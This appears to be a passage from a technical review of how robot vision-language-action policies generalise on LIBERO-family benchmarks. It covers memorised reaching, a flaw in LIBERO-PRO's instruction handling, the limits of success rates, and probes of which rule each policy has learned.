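π0.5 does well on LIBERO-Plus but badly when objects swap places. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe policies that seemed to replay a memorised movement. A policy asked to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of soup standing in its place, and when nothing was there, it still closed its gripper. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the movement.

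The benchmark's official score averages all its kinds of change. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, separate the columns:

| Policy | New appearance or wording | New positions or task | Official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95% | 0% | 52% |
| π0 | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 11% | 53% |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 83% | 55% | 72% |

OpenVLA's score is close to that of the policy that always makes the same reach. It gets more than half the marks but completes none of the tasks in which the right action had changed.

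RageVLA is Singh and Kanjilal's own policy. It trained on LIBERO demonstrations that a program had rearranged by putting objects in random places and moving tasks to other rooms and tables. The program kept only the new movements that completed the task in simulation. The other policies had trained on the original demonstrations. RageVLA also receives a list of the objects and their positions from a separate vision system. Singh and Kanjilal didn't test the two ideas separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

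The low scores on new tasks are partly due to a fault in the test. LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The robot therefore receives the old instruction but has to achieve the new goal, so even one that followed instructions perfectly would fail. The test of new wording may also use the old wording for the same reason. In an independent test, π0.5 had a success rate on new tasks of 4% with the old instructions and 26% with the correct ones. RageVLA received the correct ones and scored 52%, so with correct instructions for both, it scores about twice as high as π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instructions the other policies on the leaderboard had received.

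How far objects were moved explains much of the difference between π0.5's scores on the two benchmarks. When Singh and Kanjilal moved only the target, π0.5's success rate fell from 91% at 7 cm to 10.5% at 28 cm along one axis of the table, while RageVLA's fell from 98% to 86.5%. Along the other axis, RageVLA's success rate was only 49.5% at 28 cm, although one of the ten tasks there was impossible because the basket had been moved off the table.

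*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded less often than π0.5 with changed objects (60.2% against 96.0%) and with new wording (73.3% against 95.8%). It succeeded more often when objects swapped places (57.5% against 20.8%) and on new tasks (57.4% against 0.75%). The 0.75% figure comes from the original benchmark results, so the same doubt about the instructions applies to it.

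In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, where every trial has an instruction that changes the task. They measured only 12.3% success across three of the four task groups, and about 18% to 19% with several methods of correcting π0.5.

A general-purpose model has done much better on the LIBERO benchmarks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave OpenAI's model the training demonstrations without retraining it. For each task, the model prepared a package of guidance, example movements and small programs, then used it to control the robot. It scored almost perfectly on the LIBERO series, including LIBERO-PRO, where its package was mostly written strategies and recovery advice that it had gathered by exploring. The demonstrations helped less on tasks that differed more from them, and success on real robots varied widely between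 tasks. So a system can pass both halves of the test in simulation, but this one also had a great deal of knowledge that wasn't in the demonstrations.

### Different movements for the same task

None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a policy treats different movements as equivalent ways to do the task. LIBERO-PRO counts a trial as a success if the objects reach the required state before time runs out, so a grasp by either the handle or the rim can succeed. But a policy that has learned only the handle grasp can still score 100%.

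A direct test would make the usual movement impossible, for example by turning a cup so that its handle is against the wall and seeing whether the robot takes it by the rim. Someone could also start the arm partway through a rim grasp and see whether it finishes or goes back for the handle. In one of GPT-6-Astra's simulated tasks, an object slipped and the model switched to another of the demonstrated ways to pick it up. That is the right sort of behaviour, but one example doesn't show how often it happens.

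A benchmark that judges only the final state can also accept performances outside the intended equivalence class. For example, a robot arm that carries coffee over a laptop passes if the cup ends up in the right place, although the demonstrator might object.

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, September 2026) studied two ways of writing the same command, so it does not fill this gap, although its title suggests that it does. If a joint is at 30 degrees and should move to 45, the command can give the target, 45, or the change, +15. Anyone who has the current angle can convert one into the other exactly.

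One study tested a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after a series of commands. The model learned from commands in one of two notations and then received the same commands in the other. Each test ranked 384 real images by how well they matched the prediction, so a perfect model would give the true image an average rank of 1.

| Recordings | Usual notation | Other notation |
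|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, cabinet | 6.2 | 61.5 |
| Two-armed robot, coffee | 4.0 | 53.3 |
| Robot pushing a block | 66.2 | 169.8 |

On the cabinet recordings, the model also chose which of 32 series of commands would lead to a given image. It was correct 53.1% of the time in the usual notation and 15.4% in the other, compared with 3.1% for guessing.

Training on both notations raised the second figure to 40.1% but reduced the first to 44.3%. Adding a penalty for predictions that differed between the two notations made the model's worst disagreements much smaller, with little effect on average accuracy. For the block-pushing robot, training on both notations didn't solve the problem, and the penalty helped but somewhat worsened performance in the usual notation.

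The failure is unsurprising, because a model trained on targets would be expected to treat "+15" as an instruction to move to 15 degrees unless it had some indication that the notation had changed. Anyone who pools recordings from laboratories with different conventions could run into the same problem, but they can avoid it by converting the commands first. The experiment can't show whether a robot would accept a different movement, because the movement was the same in both notations. It also tested a small predictor on recorded data, not a policy controlling a robot.

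### What a success rate reveals about the learned rule

A success rate estimates how often a policy will succeed under conditions like those in the test. More trials under those conditions make the estimate more precise, but they don't measure how well the policy would do in a kitchen unlike the ones tested. If a policy succeeds in 10 out of 10 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 successes in a row, the limit is 0.6%.

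A policy's average success rate may not reflect its performance under any single change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT under 22 changes made before the trial began. The policy succeeded about 51% of the time on average, but it scored above 80% under 11 of the changes and 0% under 7. Scores for single changes also don't necessarily predict performance under several at once. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes lowered performance more than their separate effects would suggest.

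Policies with the same failure rate can also fail for different reasons. For each of six policies, Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed and compared that location with the predictions of three rules. Each object has a usual place, which is where it stood in the demonstrations where it was the requested object.

| Rule | The target swaps places with another object | The instruction names another object in the scene |
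|---|---|---|
| Go where this scene's task usually happens | Target's old place | Original target's place |
| Go to the usual place of the named object | Target's old place | Named object's usual place |
| Find the named object | Target's new place | Named object's present place |

Policies that follow either of the first two rules fail both tests, so success rates can't distinguish the rules. In the first test, five of the six policies closed the gripper almost only at the target's old place. In the second, three policies went to the original target, while π0, a variant of it and, in most cases, π0.5 went to the usual place of the object named in the new instruction. The shortcut score that Xing and colleagues used for π0 is similarly informative because it records which wrong task the robot did.

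Zhang and colleagues then found that the instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two competing routes, either directly or through the parts of the image that the network has linked to the object's name. Blocking the indirect route reduced the number of reaches to a moved target from 29 in 200 trials to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the policy reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so testing there would not have revealed the conflict.

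Strengthening the indirect route and suppressing the direct one raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% on one group of tasks with swapped objects. Performance on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The policy had therefore learned more about finding objects than its initial 16.6% success rate indicated.

A policy with a low success rate can also be choosing the correct target. In another group of swapped scenes, the policy SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.8% of trials but never completed the task. For LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues therefore report a separate grounding rate, which measures how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot completes the task.

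Changing one input at a time gives more direct evidence about the rule a policy has learned. In one group of LIBERO tasks, RageVLA succeeded 96.5% of the time both with and without its list of object positions. But when Singh and Kanjilal gave each object on the list another object's position and left the camera images unchanged, success fell to 21.5%. The policy was following the list, although it could succeed without it in familiar scenes. When the objects themselves had swapped places, removing the list reduced success from 96.5% to 69%.
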